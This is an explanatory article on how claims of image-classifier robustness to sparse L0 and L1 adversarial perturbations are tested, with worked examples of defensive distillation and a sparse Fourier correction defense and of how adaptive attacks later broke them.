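# Evaluating claimed robustness to L0 and L1 attacks

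## What a claim of L0 or L1 robustness says and how it is tested

An image classifier is a program, now nearly always a neural network, that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list. An adversarial example is a picture that someone has deliberately altered, usually only a little, so that the classifier returns a wrong label. Researchers described such pictures for neural networks in 2013 and have since proposed many defenses, most of which later failed. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, a set of guidelines for testing defenses, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) put much of the blame on designers who tested their defenses with poor attacks, which made the defenses look strong.

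A sparse attack leaves most of an image unchanged (L0) or is limited to a small total amount of change (L1). Three datasets recur in the tests. MNIST contains greyscale images of handwritten digits, 28 by 28 pixels. CIFAR-10 contains colour photographs in ten classes, 32 by 32 pixels with three colour channels, which makes 3,072 numbers per image. ImageNet images, at the usual size of 224 by 224, have 50,176 pixels and belong to 1,000 classes.

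No classifier withstands every possible change, since an attacker with no limits could replace a picture of a cat with one of a dog. A claim of robustness therefore needs a threat model, which Carlini and colleagues divide into the attacker's goal, knowledge and capabilities. The goal here is to cause any wrong label. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the whole model and can compute its gradients, which measure how the output responds to a tiny change in each input value. In a black-box attack, the attacker sees only the model's outputs. The attacker's capabilities are the set of allowed changes, and L0 and L1 are two ways to define that set. Nobody could refute a robustness claim that lacked a threat model, and an attack refutes a claim only if it stays within the stated threat model.

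### Two budgets and a box

Let x be the original picture, as a list of values between 0 (dark) and 1 (bright), and let δ be the attacker's change. An L0 budget k lets the attacker change at most k pixels, each to any valid colour. An L1 budget ε limits the total absolute change, |δ₁| + |δ₂| + … ≤ ε, which the attacker may spread over the values in any way. Under both budgets, the attacker must also stay inside the image box, which means that every value of x + δ is between 0 and 1, so that the result is a valid picture.

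A grey picture of four pixels, (0.2, 0.9, 0.5, 0.4), is enough to see the difference. Take k = 1 and ε = 0.5.

| Altered picture | Pixels changed | Total change | Within L0 budget? | Within L1 budget? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1.0, 0.9, 0.5, 0.4) | 1 | 0.8 | yes | no |
| (0.3, 0.8, 0.6, 0.3) | 4 | 0.4 | no | yes |
| (0.2, 0.9, 0.1, 0.4) | 1 | 0.4 | yes | yes |
| (0.2, 1.3, 0.5, 0.4) | 1 | 0.4 | yes, but outside the box | yes, but outside the box |

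Neither set contains the other, so robustness to one budget does not by itself guarantee robustness to the other. On CIFAR-10 a common L1 budget is ε = 12, which *Mind the Box* (Croce and Hein, 2021) uses. That is enough to turn four black pixels white, or to change each of the image's 3,072 values by 1/256, which nobody would see. People often describe L1 attacks as sparse, and the strongest ones often are, but *Sparse-PGD* (Zhong and Liu, 2024) points out that an L1 budget does not require sparsity. L1 changes that alter a large part of the image have also fooled models.

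An L0 budget is also ambiguous for colour images, where each pixel has three channels. Some authors count changed pixels, while others count changed channels, also called features. Zhong and Liu count a pixel as changed if any of its channels changes. A budget of k pixels lets an attacker change up to 3k channels, grouped in k pixels, while a budget of k features allows only k channel changes.

Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2022), in *Sparse-RS*, measured how much this matters on a CIFAR-10 model that Croce and Hein had trained to resist L1 attacks. They ran their black-box random search, also called Sparse-RS, with k = 24. The error was 81.0% when k counted pixels and 38.3% when it counted features. A reader who saw only "k = 24" and one of these errors could therefore take the same network for a weak defense or a fairly good one.

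The gap is less surprising when the changes are measured in L1. Sparse-RS sets every value it changes to 0 or 1, and a random choice between the two moves a value by 0.5 on average. Changing 24 features therefore produces a total L1 change of about 12, which is the budget the model trained on, while changing 24 pixels alters 72 features and produces a total of about 36. Croce and colleagues call the two threat models "not directly comparable", so every L0 number needs to be reported with its counting rule. Different rules can also distort comparisons between papers. *Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation* (Levine and Feizi, 2019) compares its ImageNet guarantee of 16 pixels with another method's guarantee of 1, but notes that the other method's unit was a single channel.

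### Upper bounds from attacks, lower bounds from proofs

The usual score is robust accuracy, the share of test images that the classifier labels correctly both before and after the attack. Robust error is 100% minus robust accuracy. The attack's success rate often leaves out images that the classifier mislabeled before the attack. Suppose a model labels 90 of 100 images correctly and an attack makes it mislabel 45 of those 90. Robust accuracy is then 45%, robust error is 55%, and the success rate over those 90 images is 50%.

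Any measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on the true one. A successful attack on an image produces an allowed change that fools the model, which anyone can check. When the attack fails, the image is counted as robust, even though the attack may have missed a change that would fool the model. A better attack can therefore lower the measured accuracy but not raise it.

Testers can try every allowed change only when k is small. With k = 1 on MNIST and 256 grey levels, there are about 200,000 changed pictures to check per image, which a computer can do quickly. But on CIFAR-10 with k = 20, there are more than 10⁴¹ ways to choose the pixels alone, without counting their colours. Testers therefore have to search for changes that fool the model, and the robustness they report depends on how well they search.

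Some attacks search within a fixed budget. A minimum-norm attack instead looks for the smallest change that works, and testers report the median size over the test images. That median is also an upper bound, because the attack may miss a smaller change that works.

A certificate proves a lower bound on robustness, while an attack gives an upper bound. In Levine and Feizi's randomized ablation, a network labels thousands of copies of an image, each with all but r randomly chosen pixels blanked out, and the classifier returns the most frequent label. If an attacker changes ρ of the image's d pixels, the label of a copy can change only if that copy keeps a changed pixel. The probability of this is Δ = 1 − C(d−ρ, r)/C(d, r), where C(n, r) is the number of ways to choose r things from n, so no label's share of the vote can move by more than Δ. On MNIST, with d = 784 and r = 45, eight changed pixels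 give Δ ≈ 0.38, so a correct digit that wins more than 88% of the vote keeps its majority however the attacker changes those eight pixels. The median certificate on the MNIST test set was 8 pixels. A black-box attack on 275 of the images needed a median of 31, so the true figure for a typical digit lies somewhere between. The loss of accuracy was modest in this case, with 96.7% of clean digits classified correctly against 99.1% for an ordinary network. Because the votes come from a random sample, each certificate holds with 95% confidence. *Certified Robustness against Sparse Adversarial Perturbations via Data Localization* (2024) compares ablation with later certificates that are deterministic.

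Most defenses have no certificate, so the only evidence of their robustness is how they perform under attack. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) note in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* that an attacker needs only one successful attack, while a defender has to show that none exists.

### Why gradient attacks struggle with these sets

The standard white-box attack is projected gradient descent (PGD). It starts at or near the original picture and repeats two steps. It first computes the gradient of a loss, a number that grows as the classifier gets worse at naming the true class, and moves in the direction that raises the loss fastest. It then projects the result, replacing it with the nearest point that the budget and the box allow. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) gives the update as x_{i+1} = Proj(x_i + α·g),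 where α is the step size and g is the steepest direction. PGD became well known for attacks under the L∞ budget, which lets every value change by up to a small fixed amount such as 8/255. Under that budget, the steepest direction is the sign of the gradient, projection is clipping, and the allowed set is a small cube, so the attack can change each value independently of the others.

Unlike a cube, the L0 set is non-convex, meaning that the straight line between two allowed pictures can leave the set. In the four-pixel example with k = 1, an attacker may turn the first pixel white or the third one black, but the picture halfway between those two has two changed pixels, which exceeds the budget. An attack that moves in small steps therefore cannot change gradually from one choice of pixels to another. The obvious projection keeps the k largest changes and discards the rest, so a pixel that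 has just begun to change is reset at every step. Zhong and Liu report that PGD₀, a version of PGD built this way, tends to get stuck at a choice of pixels that is only locally best.

The size of the changes is a separate obstacle, because a gradient describes the effect of a very small change and an L0 attacker makes the largest changes the box permits. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) bounds the resulting error. If an attack changes one pixel by v, the actual shift in the margin (the true class's score minus the best rival score) can differ from the gradient's prediction by up to λ‖v‖²/2, where λ measures how fast the gradient changes as the pixel's colour varies. This bound grows with the square of the change, so moving one colour value from 0 to 1 allows about a thousand times the error of a step of 8/255. Whether the gradient remains useful over that distance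 depends on the model, and researchers have to measure it.

The L1 set is convex, which helps, but it has sharp corners where the whole budget goes into one value. With three values, it is an octahedron. Without the box, the steepest L1 step always goes to a corner, because it puts all of ε on the value with the largest gradient. At ε = 12, that would move a single channel by 12 on a scale from 0 to 1. The box excludes those corners, and Croce and Hein worked out the steepest step within it. The attacker sorts the values by size of gradient, pushes the one with the largest gradient to the edge of the box, then the next, and stops when the budget runs out.

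In the four-pixel picture, with ε = 0.5 and gradient (1, 3, −2, 0.5), the second pixel has the largest gradient but can rise only from 0.9 to 1.0. The remaining 0.4 goes to the third pixel, which drops from 0.5 to 0.1. The step therefore changes two pixels, whereas the formula without the box would change only one. Croce and Hein show that for a random picture the step typically changes more than 2ε values, which is over 24 on CIFAR-10. The strongest adversarial examples probably lie on low-dimensional faces of the cut set, where most values are unchanged, and an attack that spreads its steps widely takes many iterations to get there.

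### When the gradient misleads

An attack can also fail because of gradient masking, in which the model's gradients do not point to changes that would fool it. Masking makes such changes harder to find but does not remove them. Athalye and colleagues examined nine defenses from the ICLR 2018 conference, all with white-box claims and none with a proof. Seven relied on gradient masking. New attacks broke six of the seven completely and the other partially, within the threat models stated in the defenses' papers.

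Masking can be accidental. The most common loss, cross-entropy, has a gradient that shrinks towards zero as the model's confidence in the true class nears 100%, and floating-point arithmetic can round it to exactly zero. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, found a CIFAR-10 model for which the gradient is exactly zero for almost every input value. A PGD attack on the cross-entropy loss left 79.67% robust accuracy, close to the model's clean accuracy of 81.30%. A similar attack using a loss that ignores the scale of the model's scores left 41.16%.

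Athalye and colleagues list five warning signs:

- One-step attacks do better than iterative ones, which suggests that the iterative attack is getting stuck.
- Black-box attacks do better than white-box attacks, although the white-box attacker knows strictly more.
- An attack with no limit on the change still fails on some images.
- Random sampling within the budget finds adversarial examples where gradient attacks find none.
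- A larger budget does not raise the success rate.

They warned that the list might miss cases. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (2022) describes one, a defense based on random noise that shows none of the five signs but can be broken by averaging the gradient over many draws of the noise.

For L0 attacks, the list can also suggest gradient masking where there is none. On an undefended ImageNet network, Croce and colleagues' black-box search reached 98.2% robust error at 50 pixels, while white-box PGD₀ reached 87.0%. The gap arose because the L0 set is hard to optimize over with gradients. A black-box attack that beats a white-box one is therefore weaker evidence of gradient masking under L0 than under L∞, but it still shows that the gradient attack overestimated robustness.

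The general remedy is an adaptive attack, which the tester designs for the complete defended system, including any preprocessing or detector. If a defense cleans up the image with a step that has no usable gradient, the attacker can run that step normally but compute gradients as if it returned its input unchanged. If the defense is random, the attacker can average gradients over many runs. By 2020 nearly every new defense came with some adaptive test, up from about a third in 2018. To see whether this had solved the problem, Tramèr and colleagues picked thirteen defenses from leading conferences, and they circumvented all thirteen with tools already in the literature. Often the original testers had taken an attack that broke another defense and had not adapted it to their own. They concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated.

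### Ensembles, and how many images

Part of the testing is easy to automate. Because attacks fail on different images, a tester can run several on the same set and count an image as broken if any attack succeeds. For example, if a model labels five images correctly and two attacks each break two of them with no overlap, four images count as broken.

| Image | Attack A | Attack B | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
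| 1 | broken | holds | broken |
| 2 | broken | broken | broken |
| 3 | holds | broken | broken |
| 4 | holds | holds | holds |
| 5 | holds | holds | holds |
| Robust accuracy | 60% | 60% | 40% |

Reporting only the better attack would give 60%. The correct figure is at most 40%, and finding it requires comparing results image by image, as Carlini and colleagues recommend, before averaging. A cascade gets the same answer with eight runs instead of ten, by running A on all five images and then B only on the three that are left.

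Later ensembles are modeled on AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein built in 2020 for L∞ and for L2, which limits straight-line distance. It combines four attacks: two versions of PGD that choose their own step size and use different losses, a minimum-norm attack called FAB, and a black-box random search called Square Attack. All settings are fixed in advance so that a defense's designers cannot weaken the test, accidentally or deliberately, through poor tuning. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published deterministic models. For 48 of them, the measured robust accuracy was lower than the original papers had reported, by more than 10 percentage points for 13 models and more than 30 for 8. For the remaining model, it was 0.03 points higher.

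One of the 49 defenses shows why the attacks in the ensemble need to differ. Its designers built its activation function to destroy useful gradients, and they reported 52.4% robust accuracy. FAB did not lower accuracy at all from its clean value of 79.28%. The two PGD versions lowered it to 39.99% and 32.34%, and Square Attack to 20.44%. The four attacks together lowered it to 18.50%, further than any of them did alone.

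Croce and Hein describe AutoAttack as a minimal test for new defenses, which is consistent with Tramèr and colleagues' point that a fixed set of attacks cannot anticipate every defense. Two later ensembles, L1-AutoAttack and Sparse-AutoAttack, cover sparse budgets.

Even with a perfect attack, the measured robust accuracy depends on which test images are used. For n images and a true robust accuracy p, the 95% margin of error is about ±1.96·√(p(1−p)/n). Near p = 50%, this is about 10 percentage points for 100 images, 3 for 1,000 and 1 for 10,000. The margin is smaller when p is close to 0% or 100%. At p = 5%, for example, it is about 1.4 points for 1,000 images. Sampling error can make the measured accuracy too high or too low, whereas a weak attack always makes it too high, and testing more images does not correct for a weak attack.

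Comparing two attacks on the same images can be much more precise than these margins suggest, because only the images on which the attacks disagree matter. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* gives an example with 1,000 ImageNet images and a budget of 50 pixels. On one model, the Sparse-AutoAttack ensemble left 28.4% robust accuracy and a newer single attack, GRS, left 26.4%. The two-point difference is smaller than either figure's sampling margin. But GRS broke 50 images that the ensemble missed, and the ensemble broke 30 that GRS missed. The difference is significant at the 5% level under McNemar's test, which uses only these disagreements. Counting an image as broken if either attack succeeded gives a robust accuracy of 23.4%, so both published figures were at least three points too high for these images.

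## Defensive distillation and the saliency map attack

The first prominent robustness claim tested with an L0 attack dates from November 2015, when largely the same team published both the attack and the defense. Both papers use targeted attacks, which succeed only if the classifier returns a particular wrong label chosen by the attacker. This is harder than causing any wrong label. With ten classes, each image provides nine tests, one for each wrong label.

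### How the saliency map attack chooses pixels

Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues introduced the Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA) in *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (2015). The Jacobian is the table of gradients of every class's score with respect to every input value. The attacker uses it to compute, for each pixel, α, the rate at which the target class's score rises as the pixel gets brighter, and β, the same rate summed over all the other classes. A useful pixel has a positive α and a negative β, and its saliency score is −α·β.

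Few single pixels meet both conditions, so JSMA scores pairs of pixels, adding the two α's and the two β's. In the paper's example, one pixel has α = 5 and β = 0.1, and another has α = −0.5 and β = −6. Neither qualifies alone, but together they have α = 4.5 and β = −5.9, which gives a score of about 26.6.

The attack is a greedy loop:

1. Compute the Jacobian at the current picture.
2. Score every pair of unused pixels. On MNIST there are about 307,000 pairs at the start.
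3. Set both pixels of the best pair to full brightness and remove them from the search.
4. Stop if the classifier returns the target label or the pixel limit is reached. Otherwise go back to step 1.

JSMA never reverses a change, so a poor early choice permanently uses up part of the budget. Papernot and colleagues set the limit at 14.5% of the pixels, or 56 pairs (k = 112). In a test, human readers correctly identified about 90% of the altered digits when up to 14.29% of the pixels had changed, and 71% above that. Against an undefended MNIST network, JSMA reached the target class in 97.10% of 270,000 attempts and changed 32 pixels on average when it succeeded.

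### Training at a high temperature

A classifier's last layer usually turns its raw class scores, called logits and written zᵢ for class i, into probabilities with the softmax function. Softmax can include a temperature T, so that the probability of class i is e^(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ e^(zⱼ/T). T is usually 1. A higher temperature brings the probabilities closer together but never changes which class is most probable.

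Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, built a defense on this. Distillation was an existing method for training a small network to copy a large one. Defensive distillation keeps both networks the same size:

1. Train a first network at a high temperature, such as T = 100.
2. Run it on the training images and record its probabilities, still at that temperature.
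3. Train a second network at the same temperature, with those probabilities as its labels.
4. Use the second network at T = 1.

The designers gave two reasons to expect robustness. First, a badly written 7 might get the label "60% seven, 40% one", which gives the second network more information than the label "seven" and discourages overconfidence. Second, they showed that, for fixed logits, a higher temperature shrinks the gradients of the probabilities. They expected the trained weights to preserve this low sensitivity after the temperature was set back to 1, but said this needed further formal analysis.

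They tested the defense with JSMA on 100 images from each dataset, which gave 900 targets. The limit was 112 features. On MNIST that means 112 pixels, but on CIFAR-10 it means 112 single colour channels. These are the shares of targets that JSMA reached:

| Training temperature | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| No distillation | 95.89% | 87.89% |
| 1 | 91% | 92.78% |
| 5 | 24.67% | 67% |
| 10 | 6.78% | 47.56% |
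| 100 | 0.45% | 5.11% |

The MNIST figure at T = 100 amounts to 4 targets out of 900. Clean accuracy changed by less than 1.4 percentage points on either dataset. The designers acknowledged that other attacks might still work, and named several to try. But they also argued, without having tried an adaptive attack, that the defense would not start an arms race, because existing attacks were already close to optimal for any model and they saw no clear way for an attacker to adapt.

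### Why the gradient vanished

The argument about sensitivity assumed fixed logits, but training changes them. A network that has to give confident answers while softmax divides its logits by 100 learns to make them about 100 times larger. When T is set back to 1, the logits are no longer divided, so the softmax receives them at their full size. In *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) found that on MNIST the absolute values of the ten logits added up to 5.8 on average in an ordinary network and 482 in one distilled at T = 100.

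A hypothetical two-class example shows how this affects an attack. Let g be the true class's logit minus the rival's. The rival's probability is p = 1/(1 + e^g), and the magnitude of its gradient is p(1 − p) times that of g's gradient. Suppose turning one pixel from black to white steadily lowers g by 8 in an ordinary network, and distillation multiplies every logit by 100.

| | Ordinary network | Distilled network at T = 1 | Distilled network, logits divided by 100 |
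|---|---|---|---|
| g before the change | 5 | 500 | 5 |
| Rival's probability p | 0.0067 | 7 × 10⁻²¹⁸ | 0.0067 |
| Gradient of p for this pixel | 0.053 | 6 × 10⁻²¹⁵ | 0.053 |
| g after the change | −3 | −300 | −3 |

The same pixel flips the label in all three columns, because multiplying g by 100 does not change its sign. But the smallest positive number in 32-bit arithmetic is about 1.4 × 10⁻⁴⁵, so a computer stores the gradient in the middle column as zero and the attacker cannot tell which pixel to change. A gap of about 104 makes p round to zero. That corresponds to a gap of 1.04 in the ordinary network, or only 74% confidence in the true class.

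The original paper contains evidence of this. Its networks ran in 32-bit arithmetic, and at T = 100 the average gradient was below 10⁻⁴⁰ for 7,908 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, compared with 8 without distillation. Papernot and colleagues took these small gradients as a sign that the network had become smoother and therefore harder to fool.

JSMA as first published used the gradients of the logits, which do not vanish in this way. Its designers told Carlini and Wagner that they had switched to the softmax probabilities when attacking distilled networks. The logit version also fails on these networks. Carlini and Wagner blame its scoring rule, which gives a change in a very unlikely class's logit as much weight as a change in a leading one, and they say that larger logits make this flaw worse. But scaling alone cannot explain the failure, because multiplying every logit by 100 multiplies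 every pixel pair's score by 10,000 and leaves the ranking unchanged. Distillation must also have changed the logits' relative sizes.

### The repaired saliency attack

Carlini and Wagner made three changes to JSMA. They divided the logits by T before the softmax and used the gradients of the resulting probabilities. They replaced the product −α·β with the difference α − β. They chose one pixel at a time instead of a pair, which made the search much faster. Because these probabilities add up to 1, β equals −α, and the rule picks the pixel that raises the target's probability fastest.

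On MNIST at T = 100, the repaired attack reached 96.4% of its targets, compared with 0.45% for JSMA in the designers' test, and changed 36.4 pixels on average. Carlini and Wagner report that the repaired attack also worked at other temperatures from 1 to 100. Against an ordinary network, it reached 86% of its targets and changed 45 pixels on average. They warn that comparing the two networks is not entirely fair because they had tuned the attack for distilled ones, but the results show no sign that distillation helped.

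Also in July 2016, *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* (Papernot and McDaniel, 2016) extended the claim to the fast gradient sign method, which moves every pixel by the same amount in a single step. Distillation at T = 100 reduced the attack's success rate on MNIST from 88.03% to under 1.5%. The logit explanation does not fully explain this result, because Carlini and Wagner later found that dividing the logits by T did not restore the attack's success, and they could not say why.

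### An L0 attack that starts with every pixel

The repaired JSMA still added pixels one by one to the set it would change. A month later, Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, published an L0 attack that instead starts with every pixel in the set and removes them step by step. It is a minimum-norm attack, so it has no fixed k.

1. **Solve an L2 problem.** Find a change δ to the permitted pixels that minimizes ‖δ‖² + c·f(x + δ). Here ‖δ‖² is the sum of the squared changes, and f is the amount by which the best other class's logit exceeds the target's, or zero if the target leads. The constant c starts very small, at around 10⁻⁴, and doubles until the attack succeeds. A change of variables keeps every pixel inside the image box.
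2. **Find the least useful pixel.** Multiply each pixel's change by the gradient of f at that pixel. The product estimates how much the pixel's change helped to lower f.
3. **Freeze it.** Return the pixel with the smallest contribution to its original value and forbid any further change to it.
4. **Repeat** from the previous solution until the L2 attack fails. The last successful picture is the result.

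The product in step 2 matters because a pixel can change a lot without affecting the classifier much. When Carlini and Wagner instead froze the pixel with the smallest change, the final images had 1.5 times as many changed pixels. The attack is greedy because it never unfreezes a pixel, so it may miss the smallest possible set of changed pixels.

Large logits do not stop this attack. It uses f, which depends directly on the logits, so it avoids the vanishing gradient of the softmax. If every logit is 100 times larger, a c that is 100 times smaller gives the same optimization problem, and the search for c finds this smaller value.

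Carlini and Wagner rebuilt the MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, distilled them at T = 100 and attacked 1,000 test images from each dataset. The attack succeeded every time, with and without distillation. These are the average numbers of pixels it changed:

| Target class | MNIST, ordinary | MNIST, distilled | CIFAR-10, ordinary | CIFAR-10, distilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easiest of the nine | 8.5 | 10 | 5.9 | 7.4 |
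| Random | 16 | 19 | 13 | 15 |
| Hardest of the nine | 33 | 36 | 24 | 29 |

A success rate of 100% means little by itself when the attack can change any number of pixels, but the average number changed is low enough to test the original claim. Random targets on MNIST needed 19 pixels on average, so fewer than one in five can have needed more than 112, or the average would be higher. The attack therefore reached more than 80% of random targets within the limit at which JSMA had reached 0.45%. On CIFAR-10, the average was 15 pixels, which is at most 45 colour channels. By the same reasoning, the attack succeeded within 112 channels more than half the time, compared with the reported 5.11%.

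Distillation did raise the averages by two or three pixels for random targets. This could be a small real gain or a difference between two training runs. To see whether temperature mattered, Carlini and Wagner trained MNIST networks at temperatures from 1 to 100. JSMA's success again fell quickly as the temperature rose, which confirms the designers' measurements. But the average size of the change that the L2 attack needed had almost no correlation with temperature (−0.05). JSMA's low success rate therefore did not imply that few such changes exist.

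The L0 attack went on to serve in tests of other defenses, including one where the attacker had to work through a preprocessing step.

### What the designers said later

Attackers could also avoid using the distilled network's gradients. *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016), by Papernot, McDaniel and four co-authors, describes how to train a substitute network on the labels that the target returns, attack the substitute, and feed the resulting images to the target. The fast gradient sign method failed when they ran it directly on distilled MNIST networks but succeeded through a substitute at every temperature they tried. The paper describes the effect of distillation as gradient masking. *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2017) later broke distilled networks with the Boundary Attack, which uses only the final label.

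Papernot and McDaniel, the two lead designers of defensive distillation, conceded in *Extending Defensive Distillation* (2017) that the defense "can now be evaded" and that it had destroyed the gradients JSMA needs instead of reducing the model's errors. They proposed a version that keeps the temperature at T = 1 throughout and adds a class for suspicious inputs. They tested it only on MNIST and called the evaluation preliminary. An optimization attack based on Carlini and Wagner's could still evade this version at some settings.

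### Logit scaling in later defenses

A defense can enlarge its logits without using a temperature. The CIFAR-10 model that Croce and Hein examined in 2020 did this, and its gradients were almost all zero. Dividing its logits by a constant made the ordinary PGD attack much stronger. Croce and Hein's scale-independent loss needs no such constant. It subtracts the largest other logit from the true class's logit, divides the result by the gap between the largest and third-largest logits, and reverses the sign. Multiplying every logit by 100 multiplies both differences by 100, so the ratio stays the same.

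*Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training* (2021) found a subtler case of gradient masking in a defense that weights some training images more than others. The masking was hard to detect unless the attacker rescaled the logits. *Exploring the Impact of Temperature Scaling in Softmax* (2025) reports "enormous robustness" to gradient-based untargeted attacks after training at high temperatures. Because defensive distillation also used high training temperatures and its robustness did not hold up, such a claim needs support from attacks that rescale the logits and from attacks that use no gradients.

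## The robust sparse Fourier transform defense

*Thwarting Adversarial Examples* (Bafna, Murtagh and Vyas, 2018) proposed a defense that, unlike defensive distillation, came with a theorem. Distillation changed how a network was trained, while this defense put a correction step in front of the network. The step tries to find the pixels that an attacker has changed and undo the changes before the image reaches the network.

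### Separating changed pixels from the picture

The discrete cosine transform rewrites a picture of n pixels as a sum of n wave patterns, each with a coefficient that gives its strength. Most natural pictures have nearly all their content in a few large coefficients, which is why JPEG compression can discard the rest. Bafna and colleagues kept s = 40 of the 784 coefficients on MNIST and 35 on Fashion-MNIST, a set of greyscale clothing pictures of the same size. Training the network on pictures compressed this way lowered accuracy by less than 1% on MNIST and less than 2.5% on Fashion-MNIST.

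A change to a single pixel, by contrast, spreads thinly over most of the coefficients, because nearly every wave passes through that pixel. An attacked picture y is therefore the sum of a part with few large coefficients (the picture) and a part with few non-zero pixels (the corruption), and in principle an algorithm can separate the two. Compression alone is not enough, because a very bright pixel also alters the large coefficients that compression keeps.

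Bafna and colleagues separate the two parts with iterative hard thresholding, an existing method that repeatedly keeps the largest values and sets the others to zero:

1. Start with the estimates of the picture and the corruption both at zero.
2. Subtract the current corruption estimate from y, apply the cosine transform and keep the s largest coefficients. They form the new picture estimate.
3. Subtract the previous picture estimate from y and keep the k largest differences. They form the new corruption estimate.
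4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for a fixed number of rounds, then turn the coefficients back into a picture and pass it to the network.

The defender has to assume a limit k on the number of changed pixels, but does not need to know where they are or how much they changed.

Suppose a picture has four pixels, all at 0.4, and an attacker raises the third to 1.0. With s = 1 and k = 1, the estimates develop as follows:

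| Round | Picture estimate (every pixel) | Corruption estimate (third pixel) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.550 | 1.000 |
| 2 | 0.300 | 0.450 |
| 3 | 0.438 | 0.700 |
| 4 | 0.375 | 0.563 |
| 5 | 0.409 | 0.625 |
| 6 | 0.394 | 0.591 |
| True value | 0.400 | 0.600 |

Compression alone would have stopped at the first row, with every pixel too bright.

### What the theorem guarantees

The theorem bounds the difference between the recovered coefficients and the s largest coefficients of the clean picture. Let τ be the overall size of the coefficients that compression discards. Each recovered coefficient is wrong by at most a constant times √(k/n)·τ, and all of them together by at most a constant times √(sk/n)·τ. These bounds hold for every attacker who stays within the budget, however large the changes are.

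But the theorem bounds only a distance between images, so it does not guarantee that the network's prediction stays the same. The network may have an adversarial example within that distance, and an attacker who knows the algorithm can search for an input that the correction step turns into that example. Levine and Feizi's ablation certificate avoids this problem because it bounds how much an attack can change the vote that decides the label.

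Bafna and colleagues discussed such an attack but thought it unclear how anyone would carry it out, since they considered their defense "non-differentiable". They suggested random starting estimates as a further safeguard but did not use them in their experiments, reasoning that current attacks were not designed to reverse engineer the defense.

The theorem also does not cover pictures as small as those in MNIST at the settings used. Its proof assumes that a picture made of a few waves cannot closely match a change to a few pixels. If you add any picture made of 3s waves to any change of 3k pixels, the sum must have at least 90% of the length it would have if the two were perpendicular. On MNIST, 3s is 120. The 120 largest coefficients of a one-pixel change hold at least 120/784, or 15%, of its squared length. If you build a picture from those coefficients with their signs reversed, scale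 it to the same length as the change, and add the two, the sum has at most 78% of the perpendicular length. The assumption therefore fails even for one changed pixel. The method may still work on MNIST, but the evidence has to come from experiments.

### The original tests

Bafna and colleagues ran three existing attacks on the network without the correction step, then measured the network's accuracy on the attacked pictures before and after correcting them. JSMA and Carlini and Wagner's L0 attack were both aimed at randomly chosen wrong labels. The third attack was the adversarial patch, a round sticker that makes classifiers label a picture as a toaster.

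| Test | Clean accuracy | Attacked | Attacked, then corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, JSMA, 10 pixels | 98.7% | 83.9% | 95.3% |
| MNIST, JSMA, 30 pixels | 98.7% | 41.0% | 86.1% |
| MNIST, JSMA, 55 pixels | 98.7% | 31.1% | 77.7% |
| Fashion-MNIST, JSMA, 55 pixels | 88.5% | 16.5% | 80.2% |
| MNIST, Carlini-Wagner | 99.0% | 0.0% | 72.8% |
| Fashion-MNIST, Carlini-Wagner | 87.8% | 0.0% | 85.7% |
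| ImageNet, patch | 76.4% | 12.0% | 59.7% |

The claim that later drew attention was 77.7% accuracy on MNIST at 55 pixels. JSMA was a weak test of it. Even without correction, the network kept 31.1% accuracy at 55 pixels, slightly more than the 29.9% it kept at 50, so JSMA must have been missing changes that would have worked. The Carlini-Wagner attack fooled the same kind of network on every image. The number of pixels it changes varies by image, and Bafna and colleagues gave that number to the correction step, although a real defender would not know it.

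The patch is about 80 pixels across and covers roughly 5,000 of an ImageNet picture's 50,176 pixels, too many for the original method, so Bafna and colleagues used a different algorithm. It tried each square block of the picture in turn, assumed the corruption lay inside it, and chose the block whose removal left the sparsest picture. On 700 images, the share with "toaster" as the top label fell from 85.7% to 4.7%.

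In all these tests, the attacker ignored the correction step. The results show that the step removes much of the damage from attacks on the network alone, but they do not measure robustness to an adaptive attack.

### The same attack through the whole pipeline

Tramèr and colleagues included the defense among the thirteen they retested in 2020. If p is the correction step and f the network, the defended system is f(p(x)). An attack on f alone finds pixel changes that would fool the network without the correction, but p then undoes many of them. Attacking f(p(x)) instead means following the gradient through both parts to search for changes that still work after the correction.

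The correction step has usable gradients. As long as the same values remain the largest, the step keeps them unchanged, and its other operations are additions and linear transforms. The output jumps only when a different set of values becomes the largest. Tramèr and colleagues therefore did not need to approximate the gradient of p. They only had to rewrite the designers' code in a library that computes gradients automatically.

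They then ran the Carlini-Wagner L0 attack on the combined system without further changes, with up to 500 gradient steps before each choice of which pixels to freeze. The attack had to change a median of 14.8 pixels, compared with the 15 they cite for an undefended model.

That comparison is rough. On an ordinary MNIST network, Carlini and Wagner's attack changed an average of 16 pixels for a random target and 8.5 for the easiest one, which an ideal untargeted attack would match. Tramèr and colleagues ran a single untargeted attack because it was ten times faster than trying every target, and accepted that it would change more pixels. The correction step might add a few pixels of robustness, or the faster attack might account for the whole difference.

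The claimed 77.7% robust accuracy at 55 pixels is too high under either possibility. If the median is 14.8 pixels, at least half the images fail well within that budget, so robust accuracy is at most 50%. Pixel counts are whole numbers, though, so a median should end in .0 or .5, and 14.8 may be a mean. In that case, at most 26% of the images could need more than 55 pixels.

### How many pixels change a digit for people

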